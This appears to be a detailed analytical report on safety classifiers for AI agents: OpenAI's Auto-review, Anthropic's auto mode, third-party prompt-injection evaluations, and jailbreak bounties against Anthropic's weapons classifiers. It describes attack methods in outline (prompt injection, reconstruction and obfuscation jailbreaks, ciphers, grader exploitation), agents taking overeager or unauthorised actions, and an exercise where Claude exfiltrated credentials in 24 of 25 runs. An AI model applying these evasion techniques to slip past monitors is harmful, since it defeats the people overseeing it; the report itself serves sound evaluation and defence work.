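OpenAI gives its classifier more facts about the environment. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and must ask for approval before going beyond the sandbox's limits. Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and OpenAI's first tests of it.

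In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation page, lists what the reviewer receives. The table compares it with the inputs to Anthropic's classifier.

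| Input | Auto mode classifier | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Messages the agent writes to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Agent's commands and requests | Yes, apart from read-only lookups | Those relevant to the request |
| Results of those commands | No | Those relevant to the request |
| Further facts about the environment | Selected checks by Claude Code, plus the user's settings | Read-only checks by the reviewer |

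As the last row shows, Anthropic's developers have to decide in advance which facts a verdict might depend on, while OpenAI's reviewer can investigate for itself, for example by reading a script before approving it. The reviewer can therefore deal with situations that nobody foresaw, but each investigation takes time and may expose it to text written by an attacker. OpenAI says the reviewer rarely investigates.

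OpenAI's tests gave the following miss rates, worked out from the detection rates that Trębacz and colleagues report.

| Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections (running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data) | 0.7% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% |

The prompt-injection figure depends heavily on which attacks OpenAI counts. When Trębacz and colleagues included every category, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. So some of those misses may be disputes over the correct label. The MonitoringBench figure is also generous, because the reviewer gets credit if it would reject any action in a trajectory, even if that action isn't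 the harmful one.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, because users approve most requests out of habit and the reviewer may have been right to reject some of them.

These results don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI made the better choice about inputs. Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and auto mode missed 17% of real ones in March, but the companies used different test cases, models and rules. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of its reviewer with and without tool results. It did find that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's intentions, which suggests that the best amount of information may change as models improve. OpenAI's automated attacks and human testers also misled Auto-review into approving commands the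 user hadn't authorised, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether the extra material it reads made this possible.

### Consent and the missing comparison

Even a complete and accurate description of the environment doesn't establish whether the user consented to an action. Suppose a user writes "start again from the last version", and `git status` shows three hours of unsaved edits. The classifier can determine what the reset would destroy, but not whether the user remembers those edits or wants to lose them. It can be equally unclear whether a user who said "get this out today" agreed to a push to a public repository.

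Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March were mistakes about consent, and facts that clarify the danger won't prevent many of those. Such facts may help indirectly, because a request that plainly covers a harmless reset may not cover one that destroys an afternoon's work. But the classifier still has to compare the request with the consequences.

A direct answer from the user is better evidence of consent than any fact about the repository. OpenAI lets a user approve a specific action after the reviewer has rejected it. The approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse if company policy forbids it. However, this requires the user to be present, which long unattended tasks are meant to avoid.

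It is also unclear how much of the improvement after the pilot came from the new facts. Anthropic counts the data-handling rules as part of the added context, but a rule can change a verdict without giving the classifier any new facts about the environment. For instance, a stricter rule against publishing confidential code could catch more leaks by making the classifier more likely to flag any push. Neither Anthropic nor Apollo has published a test that separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the facts.

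Such a test would need four versions of the classifier: the original, one with only the new facts, one with only the new rules, and one with both. Testers would run the same held-out attacks and the same harmless actions through each. The facts and rules might work only together, because a rule about public repositories does little if the classifier can't tell which repositories are public. Anthropic says it added the destination check to make the data rules enforceable. The harmless actions would matter most for the version with only the new rules, because they would show whether it caught more attacks by recognising them or by blocking more actions of every kind.

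## What tests on unseen attacks showed about auto mode

After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo Research retested it on the held-out attack set, which Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that the updated classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

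The results on held-out attacks matter most because Anthropic couldn't tailor the repair to attacks it didn't have. Anthropic therefore concludes that the repair also works on new attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) gives only the drop from 12% to 7%, which covers both attacks Anthropic had studied and ones it hadn't.

### From percentages to attacks

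Suppose the held-out set contained 1,000 attacks and the original classifier missed 12% of them.

| | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Missed before the repair | 120 |
| – of these, caught afterwards (half) | 60 |
| Caught before the repair | 880 |
| – of these, missed afterwards (2%) | 18 |
| Missed after the repair (60 + 18) | 78 |

The new miss rate is 7.8%. The classifier now catches half of the attacks it used to miss, but it misses 2% of those it used to catch. Because it used to catch far more attacks than it missed, these losses cancel almost a third of the gains. In general, the new miss rate is *m*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *m*)*l*, where *m* is the old miss rate, *g* is the share of old misses that the classifier now catches, and *l* is the share of old catches that it now misses.

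Rounding alone could explain the difference between this 7.8% and the published 7%. If "about half" means 45% to 55% and "about 2%" means 1.5% to 2.5%, the formula gives 6.7% to 8.8%. The published figure also includes the shared attacks, which a repair should handle better. And the 12% starting rate is an assumption, since Anthropic gives that figure only for the two sets combined.

The two invented examples below show why the last point matters. Each divides 1,000 attacks equally between the sets and fits every percentage that Anthropic published.

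| | Shared set: misses before → after | Held-out set: misses before → after | Both sets: miss rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets equally hard at the start | 60 → 31 | 60 → 39 | 12% → 7% |
| Held-out set much easier at the start | 100 → 50 | 20 → 20 | 12% → 7% |

In the second case, the classifier catches 10 of the 20 held-out attacks it used to miss, but misses 10 of the 480 it used to catch. Its miss rate on unseen attacks is therefore unchanged, even though the combined miss rate has dropped by five points. The break-even point is a starting miss rate of *l*/(*g* + *l*), or about 4%. A repair with these percentages reduces misses on unseen attacks if the starting rate is above that point and increases them if it is below.

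A held-out set that easy would be surprising, because Apollo built its attacks to find weak points and presumably drew both sets from the same material. The first case is probably much closer to what happened, but the miss rate on the held-out set before the repair would have settled the question.

### How many attacks the result needs

Even with equal starting rates, the result could be luck if the held-out set was small. Apollo ran the same attacks before and after the repair, so the two versions can be compared using McNemar's test. The test counts only attacks whose verdict changed, because attacks caught both times or missed both times don't show which version is better. If the repair made no difference overall, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a gain as a loss.

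With 100 attacks, the published percentages would give about 6 gains and 2 losses. If the repair did nothing, each of these eight changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as lopsided as 6 to 2, in either direction, would occur 29% of the time (74 of 256 possible outcomes). The table shows the same calculation for larger sets.

| Held-out attacks | Newly caught | Newly missed | Probability of so lopsided a result by chance |
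|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 18 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 18 | 0.000002 |

The size of the set also determines how precise "about half" is. The 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 21% to 79% if the classifier caught 6 of 12 earlier misses, but from 41% to 59% if it caught 60 of 120.

These calculations assume the attacks are independent. But testers often write several versions of one idea, and a fix that stops one version will probably stop the others. A thousand attacks made up of ten versions each of a hundred ideas could provide little more evidence than a hundred independent attacks, which would raise the probability of a chance result back towards 0.29.

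A classifier built on a language model may also give different verdicts on the same attack from one run to the next, even without a repair. Such changes go in both directions about equally often, so they could explain the 18 losses and a similar number of the 60 gains, but they can't explain why there were so many more gains than losses. The repair itself might have broken nothing. Apollo could check this by running the original classifier twice on the held-out set and counting how many verdicts differ.

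This kind of variation is more of a problem for the shared set, which Anthropic describes as a set of successful attacks. Some of them may have succeeded by luck, and attacks chosen because they worked once will tend to do worse the second time, even if the classifier hasn't changed. This effect may account for some of the combined fall from 12% to 7%.

### What neither company published

Several other results would help outsiders judge the repair. Neither Anthropic nor Apollo Research has published:

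- the number of attacks in either set
- the miss rate on the held-out set alone, before or after the repair
- the false-alarm rate before and after
- separate results for broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats
- how Apollo divided the attacks between the two sets
- separate results for the existing benchmarks and for the dynamic red-teaming.

The change in false alarms is the most serious gap, since a classifier that blocks more will also catch more unseen attacks. The 2% of newly missed attacks is weak evidence that Anthropic did something other than just make the classifier stricter, because a classifier that was only stricter should still have caught everything it caught before. This argument fails if the new misses came from random variation, and it doesn't rule out a fix that both changed the classifier's judgement and made it stricter.

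At Gusto, a payroll company that is an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure can't establish that because it includes both correct and wrongful blocks. At the March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. If Gusto's sessions are about that long or longer, false alarms alone could account for all of the 10%.

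These percentages would be much more impressive if Apollo held back a whole kind of attack for testing than if it split each of its three datasets at random.

Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. It also says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That claim has to rest on the study with paid testers and on the flagged sessions, because Anthropic gives no figure for how often people would have approved the same actions in Apollo's attacks.

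### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Apollo's inserted attacks tested what the classifier does once an agent has gone wrong. Anthropic also commissioned a test of the whole system, from the planted instruction to the harmful act. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic never had access to, and ran each one 10 times against each setup. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have irreversibly harmed the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or helping to steal a password.

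Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. The table gives the published attack success rates and the number of successes each implies.

| Agent and setting | Attack success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, no reviewer | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code, no permission checks (average) | 0.09% | about 2 of 2,160, if the average covers three models |
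| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each |

No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on (last row), but fewer than one in a thousand succeeded even without permission checks (the row above). Auto mode can therefore have prevented only about two successes. If two successes were distributed at random among equal numbers of runs with and without auto mode, both would occur without it a quarter of the time. So the test provides good evidence that these Claude models resist this set of attacks, but almost no evidence about what the classifier adds.

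The test reveals more about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, than about auto mode. Without Auto-review, 137 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and turning it on reduced that number by 69%. To learn as much about auto mode, testers would need an agent that often follows the attacker's instructions, or sessions into which they had inserted the harmful step themselves, as Apollo did.

Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 give a hint that auto mode does help. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents, but only when auto mode was on, so some attacks must have succeeded without it.

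The comparison between the companies needs some care. Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" reasoning effort, its highest level, and all the Claude models at "high", which if anything should have favoured OpenAI. It used the same in-house software to connect both agents to the browser, without the protections that each company builds into its own browser extension, so Anthropic presents the results as a measurement of the underlying models. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, which could change the result. The success rates also differed depending on whether the agent received text or worked from screenshots, and OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks.

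The source of the attacks may also have affected the results. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results so that every model in the comparison faced them for the first time. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a public competition in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. This suggests that attacks tuned on a Claude model would not necessarily be hardest on other Claude models.

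If Opus 4.7 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but less robust than its own successors, that alone would be enough to produce a result much like the one Trajectory Labs got. Attacks tuned on Opus 5 might have produced a different result.

### What zero successes can rule out

Seeing no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result.

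Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, for 720 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. But a model that detects an attack once will probably detect it again. If the repeats add no information, only 72 attempts count and the bound rises to about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

Results from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs prompt injection tests, suggest that repeated attempts overlap. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces success rates for one attempt and for up to 15. The last column of the table shows what the rate for up to 15 attempts would be if every attempt were independent.

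| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Both measured rates are lower than they would be if the runs were independent, even allowing for rounding. Attacks seem to succeed mainly in certain scenarios and to fail in others however often the attacker tries. Treating all 720 runs as independent therefore overstates the evidence in auto mode's favor, though ignoring the repeats probably understates it.

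The success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk. An attacker who gets 15 tries against Opus 5 is ten times as likely to succeed as one who gets a single try. Even at a success rate of 0.4%, a planted instruction that reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 40 times.

These bounds don't cover kinds of attack that Trajectory Labs didn't include. The calculation assumes that future attacks will be drawn at random from the same population as the 72 scenarios, but attackers have no reason to choose theirs that way.

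### Unseen attacks and adaptive attackers

Both tests used attacks that were new to Anthropic, but neither let the attacker adapt to the defence being tested. The design of Apollo's test prevented this, because an attack counted as newly caught only if Apollo had run it against the old classifier. Apollo must therefore have written the attack before the repair existed. A paired test can show whether a repair works on attacks beyond those that prompted it, but not how quickly someone who knows about the repair would get around it.

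Trajectory Labs adapted its attacks to Opus 4.7, whereas someone attacking today's users would adapt theirs to the current model with auto mode running.

Attacks can succeed much more often when attackers adapt them over repeated attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in another Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.7 without auto mode succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In the competition that CAISI describes, participants made more than 250,000 attempts and broke each of the 13 models at least once, which a fixed set of 72 scenarios might not have done. One success in so many attempts doesn't make a model weak, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed. CAISI argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

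An adaptive test of the repaired classifier would go further than Apollo's re-test. The testers would know what Anthropic had changed, attack the new version for a fixed number of hours or attempts, and revise the attacks that failed. They would then report how the number of successful attacks grew with effort. Apollo's pilot included dynamic red-teaming, which may have come close to this, but the published results don't separate it from the rest of the pilot.

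No later re-test appears to be public. Anthropic updated its announcement on 22 October 2026 to say that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but added no new test results. The published miss rates apply to the version that Apollo re-tested, and any later change to the classifier could raise or lower them.

### Anthropic's reply and the case for sandboxes

Shortly before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic said in a public interview that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison (2026), who had asked the question, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he wanted more independent confirmation on prompt injection, and he described a kind of attack he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

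Later in August, the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks from outside the tested set that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in most of his runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the samples were tiny: each variant succeeded in three or four of five runs. Three out of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Still, even one success shows that the zero result on the tested set didn't extend to every attack.

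A sound test of prompt injection could leave out this attack, so it doesn't show that Trajectory Labs made a mistake. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that the attack wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. But users care whether their machine is safe, whether or not an attack counts as prompt injection.

Rehberger says Anthropic closed his report without treating it as a vulnerability to fix. It replied that auto mode is a best-effort classifier that doesn't guarantee security, and that the real boundary has to come from isolating the agent through the operating system and controlling its network traffic. This is consistent with Anthropic's engineering account, which says that any defence based on probabilities will miss something. It fits less well with Wu's remark, or with making auto mode the default for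 people who may never set up a sandbox. Those people depend on the model's training, the scan for hidden instructions and the classifier, each of which can fail.

Claude Code's optional sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but denies network access unless the user permits it. The operating system enforces these limits regardless of what the agent intends or a classifier decides. Anthropic reports that the sandbox also cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent needs no approval for what it does inside the sandbox.

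In an internal exercise in February 2026, before auto mode launched, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with instructions that looked routine but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-layer defences depend on the user's intentions, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic has since made its rule against sending data to outside parties absolute, so the classifier might now block that step. A sandbox that keeps the credentials out of Claude's reach would prevent the theft even if the classifier missed the step.

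A classifier can also block efforts to stop an attack that has already succeeded. Willison reports that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Neither the Apollo re-test nor the Trajectory Labs evaluation has a published measure that would reveal this harmful kind of false alarm.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, since users must configure each new capability. Their rules can also be too coarse. The sandbox in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't run without them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this route to move a user's files into the attacker's account. Anthropic now checks whose account each request belongs to, as well as where it is going.

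Coding agents face the same difficulty with a site like GitHub, which hosts both private and public repositories. A sandbox that allows or blocks whole sites can't allow pushes to a private repository while blocking pushes to a public one. It will also let an agent delete a day's unsaved work if the files are inside the project folder. A classifier with the right facts can catch these mistakes, and the sandbox limits the damage from those the classifier misses.

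## Bounty hunters against Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

More is publicly known about Anthropic's text classifiers than about auto mode. Since 2024 the company has paid outsiders to jailbreak models protected by these classifiers and published the number of attempts, hours and failures for several versions.

The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), they are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, because an amateur trying to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on only one question would help that person with only one step.

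### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic builds the classifiers in four steps.

1. Researchers write a constitution, a plain-language list of content to forbid and content to allow. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
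3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old techniques.
4. The researchers train language models on the results, together with a pool of harmless queries that teaches the classifiers to leave ordinary requests alone.

The developer can repair a weakness by editing the rules and generating new examples, without first collecting real attacks. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler fix, training the main model on attacks that had succeeded, but it didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. This is partly why they adopted the rule-based method.

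The original design pairs an input classifier with an output classifier, which scores the answer while the model is still writing it because users see the text as it appears. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't take back text the user has already read, so the highest score so far is what matters. Training on that running maximum alone is unstable because each example then provides a training signal for only one token. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with every token's own score and shifted gradually to the maximum.

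### The 2024 bounty

Anthropic tested its first prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They knew how the defence was built and had two months to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

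None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. They estimated from usage logs that the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's publicity uses the cautious, low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours."

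A win required all ten answers, so much of the protection came from the hardest question. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this with a simple model of a weapons project as a chain of steps. Their best attacker got six out of ten, which they treat as a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. A project of ten independent steps would then get detailed answers at every step only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). They call the model illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection, because a real attacker can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere.

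The most successful reports relied mainly on exploiting the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others elicited very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think the scores greatly overstate how useful many of these answers would have been.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The bounty therefore showed that a filter can withstand months of attack if it refuses that much, but such a filter is too strict for a commercial product.

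### The rebuilt version

Anthropic next built classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a new constitution about chemical weapons. It also greatly expanded the list of harmless content and reset the thresholds. Compared with a model with no classifiers, refusals on real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The sample of 5,000 conversations had 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

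For the paper, Anthropic tested this version with synthetic attacks instead of paid attackers. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on. The tests included 5,681 attempts built from techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the step that multiplies training examples. Some of these techniques were designed to beat classifiers. This was the harder kind of held-out test, but Anthropic wrote both the training examples and the attacks, and it used its jailbreak collection to choose the thresholds.

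Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the bounty's queries against classifiers that were built with the improved method and covered the same subject matter as the prototype. These classifiers let through fewer attacks than the prototype and refused 1.74% of real traffic. The researchers note that the attackers had aimed those queries at a different system.

### The public challenge of February 2025

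From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let members of the public attack a demonstration containing eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement later updated with the results, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system.

Four participants cleared all eight questions, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because that participant had given the model parts of an answer. The other two had no single method that met the rules. Successful approaches included ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for revealing words, and prompt injection. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

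The contrast with the 2024 bounty is weaker than it looks. If universal jailbreaks turned up at the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours would produce none about 28% of the time. Anthropic also added cash prizes on the third day of the challenge, and the first complete runs came three days later. The prizes may have drawn better attackers, or people may have needed the practice.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could watch for users who keep triggering them and fix the weakness. The first point holds for amateurs, but an expert can often judge an answer by reading it.

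### Judging a question and its answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two recurring weaknesses that Anthropic found as it kept attacking the two-filter design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them, so the input filter doesn't detect the request. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to the output filter.

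Both methods weaken the model they are meant to exploit. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack that combined the two methods and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacked scores, which suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

Anthropic's fix is the exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the question. If a user has established that a kitchen ingredient's name will stand for a dangerous chemical, the answer looks like a recipe, and a filter that reads only the answer has to treat it like any other recipe. Auto mode's classifier has the same problem when it must judge a push without information about the destination. In the jailbreak, though, the missing information is already in the conversation, so a classifier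 that reads both the question and the answer can decode the answer.

The exchange classifier helps against reconstruction attacks because it checks the answer as well as the prompt. The prompt in these attacks looks harmless, but the request begins to show in the answer once the model starts joining the pieces. The classifier first checks the prompt alone, then rechecks the whole exchange as each batch of new tokens arrives.

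Anthropic used its standard input classifier for this, without any special training. As with auto mode, much of the fix was giving the classifier more text as input. But the change also meant that answers were checked by a larger model than the one behind the old output filter. The larger model may explain some of the improvement, and it accounts for the 50% rise in computation.

### Making the check affordable

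Cunningham and colleagues first reduced compute use by putting a lightweight exchange classifier in front of a more compute-intensive one. The lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes on the roughly 10% it flags as suspicious. With newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

The production system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As Claude writes, it represents the text internally as large sets of numbers. The probe turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a harm score, which takes almost no extra compute because Claude has already computed the numbers. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged.

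Harmful answers often open harmlessly, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe to give intermediate harm scores to any opening that harmful and harmless answers share. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty.

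Researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. It did almost as well as the more compute-intensive classifier, and combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the second classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, decides those cases. As with auto mode's quick check, traffic the probe doesn't send on isn't checked again.

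### The 2026 results

Outside attackers tried to break each design. In the table below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
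| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. Nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions in even half the detail an undefended model would give. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

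These attacks were adaptive, unlike those in Apollo's re-test of auto mode, but the evidence is limited because few of them succeeded. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old filters, it would still have come out this far ahead about a quarter of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old filters. If the newer designs were no better, they would have done this well by comparison about 4% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between campaigns, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

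The absence of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks that worked at half detail against the old filters. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts.

The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the production system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of queries, including any it was right to flag. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but the old design refused only 0.073% by the time of their tests, so most of the improvement came before the exchange classifier. Compute use fell much more, by a factor of over 40 relative to the single exchange classifier.

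Anthropic has since used the same method to reduce false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the constitution, with advice from outside experts, to exempt more harmless uses. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful content.

### When nobody wins the bounty

When nobody wins a bounty, the reason may be only that skilled attackers chose to spend their time on other things. Sharma and colleagues concede that participants had little reason to go further once an answer reached half the unguarded model's detail, which was enough to earn a payout, and that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The programme paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, and fewer than half of the people invited were active.

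In response, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 for the two-stage and production systems, shifted money from partial successes to universal ones, and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. It also gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. Per hour of attack, the production system's result is therefore better evidence than the 2024 result.

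But a footnote in the 2026 paper supports the objection. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak for the two-stage system that produced answers matching an unguarded model's on every question. Expert attackers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether attackers that skilled tried the production system, although they thank government testers for attacking various versions.

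The total of thousands of hours can also overstate the effort a determined attacker needs, because it includes the work of everyone who tried and failed. The times for successful attacks are a better guide. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks for the old filters reported an average of 27 hours each, and the only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

Anthropic now wants its own testers to find more jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined, according to a list of planned safeguards reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Company staff can work for longer and with better tools than most bounty hunters, but they lack outsiders' independence.

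### When the classifier is not running

During the 2024 bounty, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, which nobody else had found. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a software bug sent users up to 128 more tokens before the text stopped. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from such cases that a bug in the surrounding software can work as a jailbreak even when the classifier is perfect. They also warn that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people.

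There was a much larger gap in Anthropic's safeguards while the bounty hunters were working. Press accounts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, say that the biological classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with Claude models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges were involved. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with weak screening.

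The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. Anthropic needs some switch like this because it deliberately gives certain users access without these classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, stresses the loss of the record because it meant that nothing from these platforms reached a reviewer.

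Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* and The Next Web both report that Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and that all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a weapon would take sustained use, and most of the conversations were short.

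The review could have missed a malicious person working for a vendor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have got hired, for example as a red-teamer. Their conversations would have looked like red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of the 378 conversations that did, so each had about an 8% chance of being read.

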